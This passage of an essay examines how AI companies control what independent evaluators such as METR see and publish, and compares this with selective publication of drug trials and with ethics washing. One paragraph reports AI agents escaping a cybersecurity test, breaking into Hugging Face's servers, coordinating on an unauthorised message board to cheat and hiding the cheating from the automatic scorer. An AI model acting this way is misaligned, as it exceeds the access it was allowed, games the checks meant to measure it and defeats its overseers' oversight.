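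In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the public depend on how much the evaluators saw.

### Where information can get lost

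An engagement usually starts with an agreement about what the evaluator will study, for how long, and what it may publish. A company can keep a subject out of the report by leaving it out of this agreement, without editing the report itself. For example, if the agreement covers only how often the company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the evaluator has no right to ask when managers found out about the problem.

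Money is less of a problem with METR, the nonprofit that has done much of this work. METR runs on donations, though companies give it free access to their models, and its standard policy is not to take payment for independent assessments. But it can't do these assessments unless companies keep inviting it, so the companies still have some influence.

The company decides which systems to open to outside evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

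Evaluators also need a contact inside the company to find the right data, explain it and arrange interviews. The contact may not know who has the answer, or a manager may insist on sitting in on an interview. When an employee gives a short answer, the evaluator can't easily tell whether she has nothing more to say or isn't sure what she is allowed to say.

Evaluators can make it easier for staff to talk by keeping what they hear confidential. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company, but it also leaves few people at METR able to notice a gap in a colleague's evidence.

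Finally, the company reads the draft and may redact it. Most redactions probably matter little. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the evaluators had taken out: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of these cuts had affected the conclusions or the tone.

### The Hugging Face investigation

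In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's copy of METR's report (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 had joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators covered only how the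 agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation.

### The three dismissals

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He also studied whether people can monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Mikita Balesni worked on the investigation too, and was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. According to the letter they later wrote, she also coined the term "pacing", which became the slogan of a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

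On September 1, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the security concerns it had raised. On September 12, Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. By the end of the month, OpenAI was investigating its own staff or had already done so.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI said that day that the researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

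The researchers answered on October 8 with an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak and colleagues denied leaking to The Information and said the article had undermined their own work. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ considerably, so treating the dismissals as a single case is a mistake.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports his description of a security guard taking his badge and walking him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

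Balesni communicated with outsiders about the joint commitments on readable reasoning. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, believed that senior people supported him, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI may think he removed too little, or that he needed permission he didn't have. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

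By Wang's account, OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, a matter unrelated to evaluators. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is the whole story, dismissal seems harsh, but OpenAI says its investigation found a pattern of misconduct.

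On October 9 OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader praised the three researchers' safety work in an internal memo and denied that the company had retaliated. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. This suggests the sharing was part of OpenAI's case, though the company did not link the dismissals to METR in its comments to Fortune.

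### What neither side has shown

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It didn't directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the rules. The researchers' letter doesn't include the messages or documents that would support it, though they may not be free to publish them. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, and say OpenAI never raised this with them. No outside body appears to have examined either account.

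The two sides contradict each other most directly over the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but according to the letter they "were being developed in real time". Dated copies of the policies would largely settle this. If a rule from early August required written approval before anyone answered METR, and Korbak ignored it, OpenAI has a good case. If OpenAI wrote the rule in September, it punished him for something it had allowed. Both sides could be partly right, for example if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidentiality but hadn't decided how it applied to an evaluator working in its own offices.

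A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for telling an evaluator too much. Suppose METR is investigating a break-in and an employee gives it the training plans for next year's model, which METR doesn't need and now has to protect. But an employee who explains why the agents behaved as they did is helping with the work OpenAI invited METR to do.

The dismissals are also not good evidence that OpenAI punishes people for their opinions. All three researchers had posted on X in September about safety or slowing the AI race, but so had many of their colleagues. Signing the petition can't have been enough to get someone fired, since 394 people signed it.

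### OpenAI's new agreements with assessors

The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI has not stopped working with METR. On November 16 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of OpenAI's choice of evaluators and thought the planned investigations valuable, but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. It presented the arrangement as fulfilling a weaker one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz hoped that OpenAI would treat this first phase as a step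 towards keeping Altman's promise.

The letter also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any rules on this. Agreements with assessors can't take the place of such rules unless staff know the terms. An employee still needs to know whether she can answer a question slightly beyond the agreed subject, and whom to ask if she isn't sure.

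### What Anthropic redacted

METR's staff spent far longer at Anthropic, working there for over eleven weeks, until October 29. They interviewed about fifteen people to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

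METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating what is missing. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and in return METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

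Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since competitors could copy new methods if the evidence showed which ones had worked, and anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast should want to avoid that. Withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered, because they can't see the redacted passages to judge whether a competitor could use them.

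The timing makes the motive harder to guess. METR published its report between Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing and its first day of trading. Evidence of very fast progress might have pleased investors and alarmed regulators, so Anthropic had reasons both to publish it and to hide it.

METR's objections to redactions are more believable because it often says when redactions don't matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR also read an unredacted report on one of Anthropic's models that spring, and discussed the public version's redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

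| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The agents' attack on Hugging Face | Whether AI is speeding up the company's research |
| Time on site | Six days in total | Over eleven weeks |
| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts, nearly all from one week, and conversations with staff | Data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and about fifteen interviews |
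| Payment to METR | None | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Important redactions | None, except where the report notes them | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A statement about redactions covers only what a company removed from the report, not subjects that the agreement left out, so the last row doesn't show that OpenAI was more open than Anthropic. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The investigators looked at neither because OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to 13.

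### What readers can still learn from the Anthropic report

Readers can see METR's estimate from benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but much weaker evidence that its speed has doubled. Readers have to take more on trust with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

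Anthropic also let METR publish things that were awkward for the company. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

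METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had made redactions mainly to protect its image, it would probably have cut the comparison between its public and private reports first. It didn't, which makes its stated reason for the redactions more believable but doesn't prove that every cut was necessary.

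### Did the dismissals silence anyone?

A redaction statement cannot cover an answer that an employee decided not to give. Korbak et al. wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They know people at OpenAI and may well be right, but they have an interest in showing that the company did harm by firing them. No current employee appears to have publicly confirmed this under their own name, but that doesn't settle much, because employees may keep quiet out of fear or because they have no complaint.

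Evaluators' records would be better evidence. Suppose that before October, OpenAI's staff answered 45 of METR's 50 questions within a day, but afterwards only 25 of 50, while the rate at Anthropic stayed the same. Something would have changed at OpenAI, but it might not be fear, since a new approval rule could also slow replies. An outsider could find out by anonymously surveying staff about whether they had held back an answer, and why. OpenAI could also compare how many people volunteer to work with evaluators now with how many did in the summer.

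Even a justified dismissal can deter other staff from talking to evaluators. If Korbak did break a clear rule, his colleagues can't see the evidence. They know only that METR's main contact lost his job and said it was because of how he had talked to METR. Whistleblower law probably wouldn't protect them if they talked to a private group like METR, so they have good reason to be careful.

Even a small risk adds up over many conversations. Imagine a researcher who expects evaluators to ask her 40 questions and thinks each frank answer gives her a 1 in 200 chance of losing her job. Answering all 40 frankly would raise that chance to about 18%. She can avoid nearly all of this risk by saying she needs to check first, and nobody would blame her. But if each approval took two days, a six-day investigation would have time for only three rounds of questions.

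Some deterrence is useful. If an employee gives an evaluator users' private conversations for no good reason, colleagues should learn not to do the same, but they can only learn this if they know what the employee did. Privacy may limit what OpenAI can say about three individuals. OpenAI could still publish its rules on working with evaluators without mentioning the dismissals, and include examples of what staff may tell METR without asking anyone.

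## How much selective publication removes from the record

Nobody can count the answers that staff withhold from an outside evaluator, and the papers a company decides not to publish are nearly as hard to count. Researchers have been able to count unpublished drug trials because a company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must tell a regulator about its trials before it knows the results. Researchers can then compare the regulator's list with the journals to see which trials are missing.

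### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) examined trials of 12 antidepressants that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved since 1987. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application, along with the trial's exact methods. After the trial, it must report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians check. This makes it hard to drop a failed trial or change what the trial was supposed to measure.

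The researchers collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with 12,564 patients, then searched medical databases for an article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the company, eventually by certified letter.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
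| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read everything in the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful (94%). In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 were successful (51%). The 23 unpublished trials explain about half of this gap. Without them, 37 of the remaining 51 (73%) would still have looked positive if the journal articles had reported every result accurately. The rest of the gap comes from 11 articles that made unsuccessful trials look successful.

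Each of those 11 trials had failed on the main measure the company had chosen in advance. In nine, the authors left that result out of the article, and in two they gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

Turner and colleagues also calculated how much better the drugs looked in the journals than in the FDA's data. They measured effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average benefit over placebo would be about 2.5 points by the FDA's figures and about 3.3 by the journals'.

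By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 in the trials that reached a journal and 0.15 in those that didn't. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31, the average across all the trials, to 0.37. The way authors wrote up the published trials raised it further, to 0.41.

An error of this size can make later trials too small. A new trial needs about 95 patients on the drug and 95 on placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting the published effect of 0.41, but about 165 in each group if the true effect is 0.31. A scientist who trusted the journals and recruited 95 per group would have only about a 57% chance of detecting that the drug works.

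When the researchers combined all the trials of each drug, it still beat placebo. It is unclear who was responsible for the missing papers, because some companies may never have submitted them and some journals may have rejected them. Some trials may also have had real flaws, which companies often cite when they dislike the results. Turner and colleagues answered that these companies had ample money and expertise, and owed the patients who took part a public reason for not publishing.

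### Betty Dong's contract

The FDA's files show that results went missing but not how. The best-known case of a company using a contract to block a paper involved Synthroid, a thyroid drug that dominated a market worth $600 million a year. In 1987 its maker, Flint Laboratories, approached Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, about comparing Synthroid with three rival products, which both sides expected it to outperform.

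According to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), Dong's contract stated that her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. The university's rules forbade such a veto, but the university had no general system for checking these contracts centrally until 1993, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

By the end of 1990 her results showed that all four products were equivalent. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. The university investigated twice and found only minor problems. The medical journal *JAMA* sent the paper to five reviewers, some of whom disclosed that they consulted for Boots, and accepted it in November 1994.

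Dong withdrew the paper 12 days before its publication date. A university lawyer had told her that, because of the clause, the university would not defend her team if Boots sued. Boots was trying to sell its drug business at the time, and BASF bought it that March for $1.4 billion. Company employees then published Dong's data without acknowledging her team and reached the opposite conclusion. Their article appeared in a journal where one of them was an associate editor.

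The company's president said he had "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". He dropped his opposition in November 1996, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story and the FDA found that the company was making misleading claims about Synthroid without disclosing Dong's results. *JAMA* published the paper in 1997 without changing its content.

Dong's team had estimated that patients could save $356 million a year by switching to the other products. At that rate, the two years between the planned and actual publication cost them at most about $700 million, since many would have stayed with Synthroid anyway. Rennie was not neutral, because he was a deputy editor of the journal the paper had been withdrawn from, but he conceded that individual patients' hormone levels had varied between products, which might matter to someone switching.

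### What universities accepted

Dong's contract was less unusual than the university's rules suggest. In 2005 Michelle Mello and colleagues published a survey of research administrators at 107 American medical schools. More than 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether it was published. But half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analysis. A sponsor with both rights has little need to block a paper because it can already shape what the paper says.

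Administrators may claim higher standards than their contracts meet. For *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) instead read the plans for 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 plans that mentioned an agreement on publication, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to reject papers or at least to review them, and 39 let the researchers publish without restriction.

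The wording was often so vague that Kasenda and colleagues had to count vetoes and rights to comment together, so the 86% includes companies that could comment on a paper but not block it. An earlier Danish study by Gøtzsche and colleagues, which they cite, found that sponsors could have blocked publication in half of 88 trials.

Readers of the resulting articles rarely learned about these terms. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 of the plans to an article, and 197 of those articles did not mention the agreement. In 25 articles the authors implied that they had been free to publish as they liked, but 18 of the corresponding plans contained a restriction.

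An AI company doesn't need such a clause to control its safety staff, because it employs them and owns what they write. They also have no university that might defend them, as Dong's did at first.

### Ghostwriting and the Vioxx papers

A ghostwriter drafts a paper without being listed as an author, and a guest author is listed on work that other people did. Lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx gave outsiders a rare look at both practices by making Merck's internal documents public. Merck withdrew the drug because of links to heart attacks and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, according to Fierce Pharma's *JAMA: Merck paid docs for bylines*.

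Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine led a study of these documents. His team reported that Merck staff and writing firms hired by Merck prepared papers and then recruited academics as authors. Ross told American Medical News (2008) that he doubted Merck was the only company doing this.

One of the academics, Dr. Ferris, replied that he had played a substantial part in preparing the paper Ross's team cited and did not take part in guest authorship. Merck's side pointed out that several of the critics had been paid consultants for people suing the company, which the journal had disclosed. Both replies are reasons to be careful about individual papers, but the documents came from Merck's own files, so they are good evidence that the practice existed.

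Ghostwriting doesn't necessarily remove a result. A comparison like Turner's would not detect a ghostwritten article that gave the main result correctly. But readers lose the assurance that an independent scientist analysed the data and chose the wording. AI companies have less use for guest authors because their researchers sign their papers openly. Google's order to Timnit Gebru in 2020 would instead have removed the names of people who had done the work.

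### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, ran Study 329 to test the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) on 275 adolescents. A 2001 article on the study called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective", as quoted by Doshi (2015), an editor at *The BMJ*. The company sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to young people, a use the FDA had not approved. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications firm had drafted the article with limited input from its named authors.

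In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data on children. Independent researchers later obtained the original data and published a new analysis in 2015. On a standard depression scale, patients on paroxetine improved by 10.7 points and those on placebo by 9.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. MDedge reported that the drug did no better than placebo on any outcome the company had specified in advance.

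The new analysis also found more psychiatric harm among patients on paroxetine. Some of this had been hard to see because of how it was labeled. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, the researchers concluded that the original team had filed certain events under terms such as "mood lability" when "suicidality" was more accurate. They could correct this only by reading the forms doctors had filled in for each patient, and they had those for 34% of the participants, so they may have missed other cases.

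Of these examples, Study 329 most closely resembles what publication review can do to an AI safety paper. The trial was published with plenty of data, so nobody looking for missing studies would have noticed a problem. A reader would have needed the original plan to see that the authors had changed the measure of success, and the patients' files to see what the mild labels covered. Lawyers made a smaller change of the same kind when they replaced "dangers" with "risks" in Nicholas Carlini's paper.

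### What trial registration changed

These scandals helped persuade journals and legislators to require registration. Before enrolling the first patient, the people running a trial publicly record what they will test, on how many patients, and which outcome will decide whether it worked. Anyone can then question why a trial produced no article, or check whether a published article changed the main outcome. According to Psychiatric News (2005), registration keeps companies from changing their analysis plan once the data are in.

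Researchers who can choose which outcome to report after seeing the results are much more likely to report a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes that each have a 1 in 20 chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If they have to name one outcome in advance, the chance that it looks good is only 5%.

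The US government opened its public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would accept only trials registered in advance, and the next year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many US trials and required sponsors to post basic results, whether or not a journal published them.

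*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the 15 that failed, seven (47%) were published as failures, up from 11% for the older drugs on the new paper's slightly different count. Six were never published, and a single article combined the other two into a favourable result. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. The 0.05 gap was half the earlier one and disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had most clearly approved.

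The improvement was uneven. The researchers found no distortion for the two drugs approved in 2013. But for vilazodone, approved in 2011, five of the companies' seven trials had failed, and a doctor searching the journals would have found only the two successes.

In the 2022 paper's list of trials, all 22 with a number from a public register were published in a journal in some form, though two appeared only in the merged article. Only two of the eight trials without a number were published. The unregistered trials were probably older, so a general change in attitudes could explain some of the difference. But the difference is also what one would expect if companies find it harder to hide a trial that the public knows about.

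Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a much larger change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Some of the earlier successes may have come from researchers choosing the outcome after seeing the data.

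But much besides registration changed between the two periods. Standard treatment for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. These explanations are hard to separate with only 55 trials. The antidepressant trials offer a rough check because, throughout, companies had to fix their main outcomes with the FDA in advance. The share of those trials with positive results barely changed, from 51% to 50%. This is consistent with registration causing some of the fall in positive heart trials, but depression and heart disease are too different for the comparison to be conclusive.

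Registration rules also need enforcement. By 2022, according to Turner and colleagues, the US government had not collected more than $5 billion in potential fines from sponsors that failed to post results on time. Many journals that required advance registration were still publishing trials registered late or not at all.

### Counting AI companies' safety papers

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so researchers have counted what companies publish. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model that read titles and abstracts, the team classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability and sorted them into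 eight subjects.

The researchers divided credit for papers with authors from several institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received half the credit. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities produced 3,578. About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

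The companies mostly studied how to train a model to behave and how to test it before release. The researchers searched separately for words related to risks in everyday use, such as medical and financial settings, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. Only 67 company papers (4%) matched, including nine on medical settings and six on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. None dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots. Universities had come to do most of the research on bias.

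Strauss and colleagues argued that companies have commercial and legal reasons to avoid these subjects. That is plausible, but university researchers neglected the same subjects almost as much. Only 217 of their papers (6%) matched, and most of those papers didn't need approval from a company lawyer or press officer. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67. This is a small difference over five years, but the universities' rate is a low standard because universities lack the companies' data on how people use chatbots.

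The method could also miss relevant work. For example, a search for "addictive" won't find a paper on emotional dependence that never uses the word. The researchers left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. One of OpenAI's most cited papers was also missing from the data. The count stops in March 2025, before OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. Different inclusion criteria would also change the totals. An earlier count by Delaney and colleagues, which supplied some of the data, covered only technical safety work done before release.

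The researchers also found fewer public papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They suggested that the lab might be holding back research for competitive reasons, but they cited the Financial Times report on DeepMind's embargo, so this is not separate evidence of the embargo. They also noted that the lab was turning from a research institute into the maker of Gemini, and people building a product write fewer papers even if nobody stops them.

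### The missing denominator

To calculate the share of studies that a company suppressed, one has to know how many it began. That number is known for the older antidepressants (74 studies) but not for AI safety research.

Suppose that two AI companies each publish 20 safety studies, of which 16 are reassuring and four are worrying. The first company ran only those 20. The second ran 50 and withheld 30, all of them worrying. Readers would see 80% reassuring results from both companies, even though only 32% of the studies the second company ran were reassuring.

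Counting the topics a company publishes on doesn't show how much research it has withheld. If a company has published nothing on whether its chatbot makes lonely people dependent, it may have withheld its findings or never studied the question. The decline in company research on bias is just as ambiguous. The dispute over *Stochastic Parrots* may have discouraged such work at Google, but companies may also have come to see other problems as more urgent.

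Statisticians have tried to use published studies alone to detect whether others are missing, for example by looking for a shortage of small trials with poor results. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no such test was known to work reliably. Detecting missing studies would be even harder in AI safety, where papers measure different things on different models and seldom repeat each other.

Medical researchers have a second way to count trials, published or not, in the archives of ethics committees, which Kasenda and colleagues used. An ethics committee has to approve the plan for a drug trial because the trial involves patients. An AI company can test its own model without recruiting anyone or getting outside approval. It may also be hard to say what counts as one study. A team can run thousands of automated tests in an afternoon, mostly to find out whether a question is worth pursuing,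 and a register that included them all would be useless.

AI companies may not hide as much as the makers of antidepressants did. Those makers wanted to show that their drugs worked, whereas AI safety researchers can gain attention from an alarming result, such as Anthropic's blackmail test. Selective publication may even exaggerate some dangers. If 20 teams each look for a new kind of deception and only the one that finds it writes a paper, readers will think it is more common than it is.

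There are a few partial totals against which to compare what gets published. Meta's total of nearly 180 approved virtual-reality studies is one, but without a list of the studies, outsiders can't check how many Meta published. METR's table of the evidence behind its Anthropic report is more useful because it also covers evidence that readers can't see.

Outsiders could also use a company's earlier system cards as a partial list of the safety tests it might have run on a new model. If a company reported 20 tests for one model and only 17 of them for the next, outsiders could ask why the other three were missing. The company might have replaced them with better tests, or the new model might have done badly on them. This method can't find a test the company has never mentioned, and a company could avoid the question by reporting fewer tests from the start.

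## Whether in-house ethics work is ethics washing

Selective publication does more harm when a company also advertises its safety research, because people who admire the research may conclude that the product is safe. Critics call this ethics washing. They often use the term as an insult, but it is based on an argument whose parts can be examined separately.

### The charge as an argument

1. The company pays for ethics or safety work and shows it to the public.
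2. It controls what the people doing the work may say, so unwelcome findings come out less often or in milder terms.
3. Because of the work, the public trusts the company more or legislators regulate it less.
4. The company's conduct does not justify that trust or leniency.

The critics conclude that the work misleads the public, even if everyone doing it is sincere. In the hypothetical medical chatbot case, if reviewers delete the 12% failure rate among sick users, the researchers' good reputation makes the reassuring 97% figure more convincing.

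Communications review matters mainly to the claim about control. If the company let the team publish the 12% figure, it would still be paying for visible work and might still gain trust from it, but readers could judge whether the company deserved that trust.

A company could also publish everything its ethics staff find and then ignore it. The public would then know what the staff found but overestimate their influence. This seems to be common, based on interviews with ethics staff who could rarely get product teams to act. Communications review can hide this problem too, by stopping staff from saying that nobody acted on their results.

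The claim about trust and regulation has the weakest support. Critics mostly argue from examples and seldom measure whether ethics work changes what the public or legislators think.

### Ethics in place of law

The early critics worried mainly about regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that policymakers had come to treat ethics as the easy alternative to law. He described a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for a scandal in which the company had obtained 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. This is one critic's account of one panel, but it illustrates his point that having good values doesn't show that a company obeyed the law.

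Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning voluntary AI guidelines based on rights that Europeans already had. He asked why it didn't simply enforce those rights.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped write those guidelines and came away disappointed. His slides for the European Parliament, *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), define ethics washing as "organizing and cultivating ethical debates" to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He counted 23 company representatives and only four philosophers among the expert group's 52 members.

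The group had asked Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the pair's list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members successfully pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the guidelines. The group had also suspended its discussion of laws to finish the guidelines, which gave companies more time without binding rules.

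However, two academics, rather than companies, pushed for one of the deletions. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw unless the group cut a section on long-term risks such as conscious machines. In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger himself called the result the best in the world on the subject. The ethics debate may have delayed regulation, but the EU later passed a binding AI Act that bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring.

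Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, distinguished "ethics bluewashing", in which an organisation uses misleading claims or superficial measures to look more ethical than it is, from "ethics lobbying", which exploits ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good laws. A company that exaggerates its safety work to reassure parents, but supports strict legislation, is bluewashing but not ethics lobbying. Floridi's main remedy for bluewashing was public evidence of what companies actually do, which publication review can keep from the public.

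### Sincere people and useful reputations

By 2020 some people were using the charge of ethics washing to dismiss ethics altogether. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) opposed both ethics washing and this dismissal. She objected to treating moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political action or ivory-tower talk, because people need moral reasoning to choose between policies. When an employee says her company should warn sick users about its chatbot, she is making a moral argument that may be right even though the company pays her.

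This is a good defence of ethics as a subject, but it doesn't clear any particular company, since an ethics team can reason well and still serve as advertising. In the essay collection *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) describe ethics as a commodity that gives companies legitimacy and helps them co-opt their critics. On this view, a company has good reason to hire sincere people, because a respected critic's reputation is worth more to it than a loyal employee's. Google's hiring of Timnit Gebru fits this account, although its later treatment of her suggests such critics are hard to control.

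The disagreement is partly about what "tech ethics" means. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) points out that some people use the term for the whole public debate about technology, while others use it only for efforts that companies lead. Companies' influence over their own programmes is much easier to establish than their influence over the wider debate.

### The Grey Hoodie study

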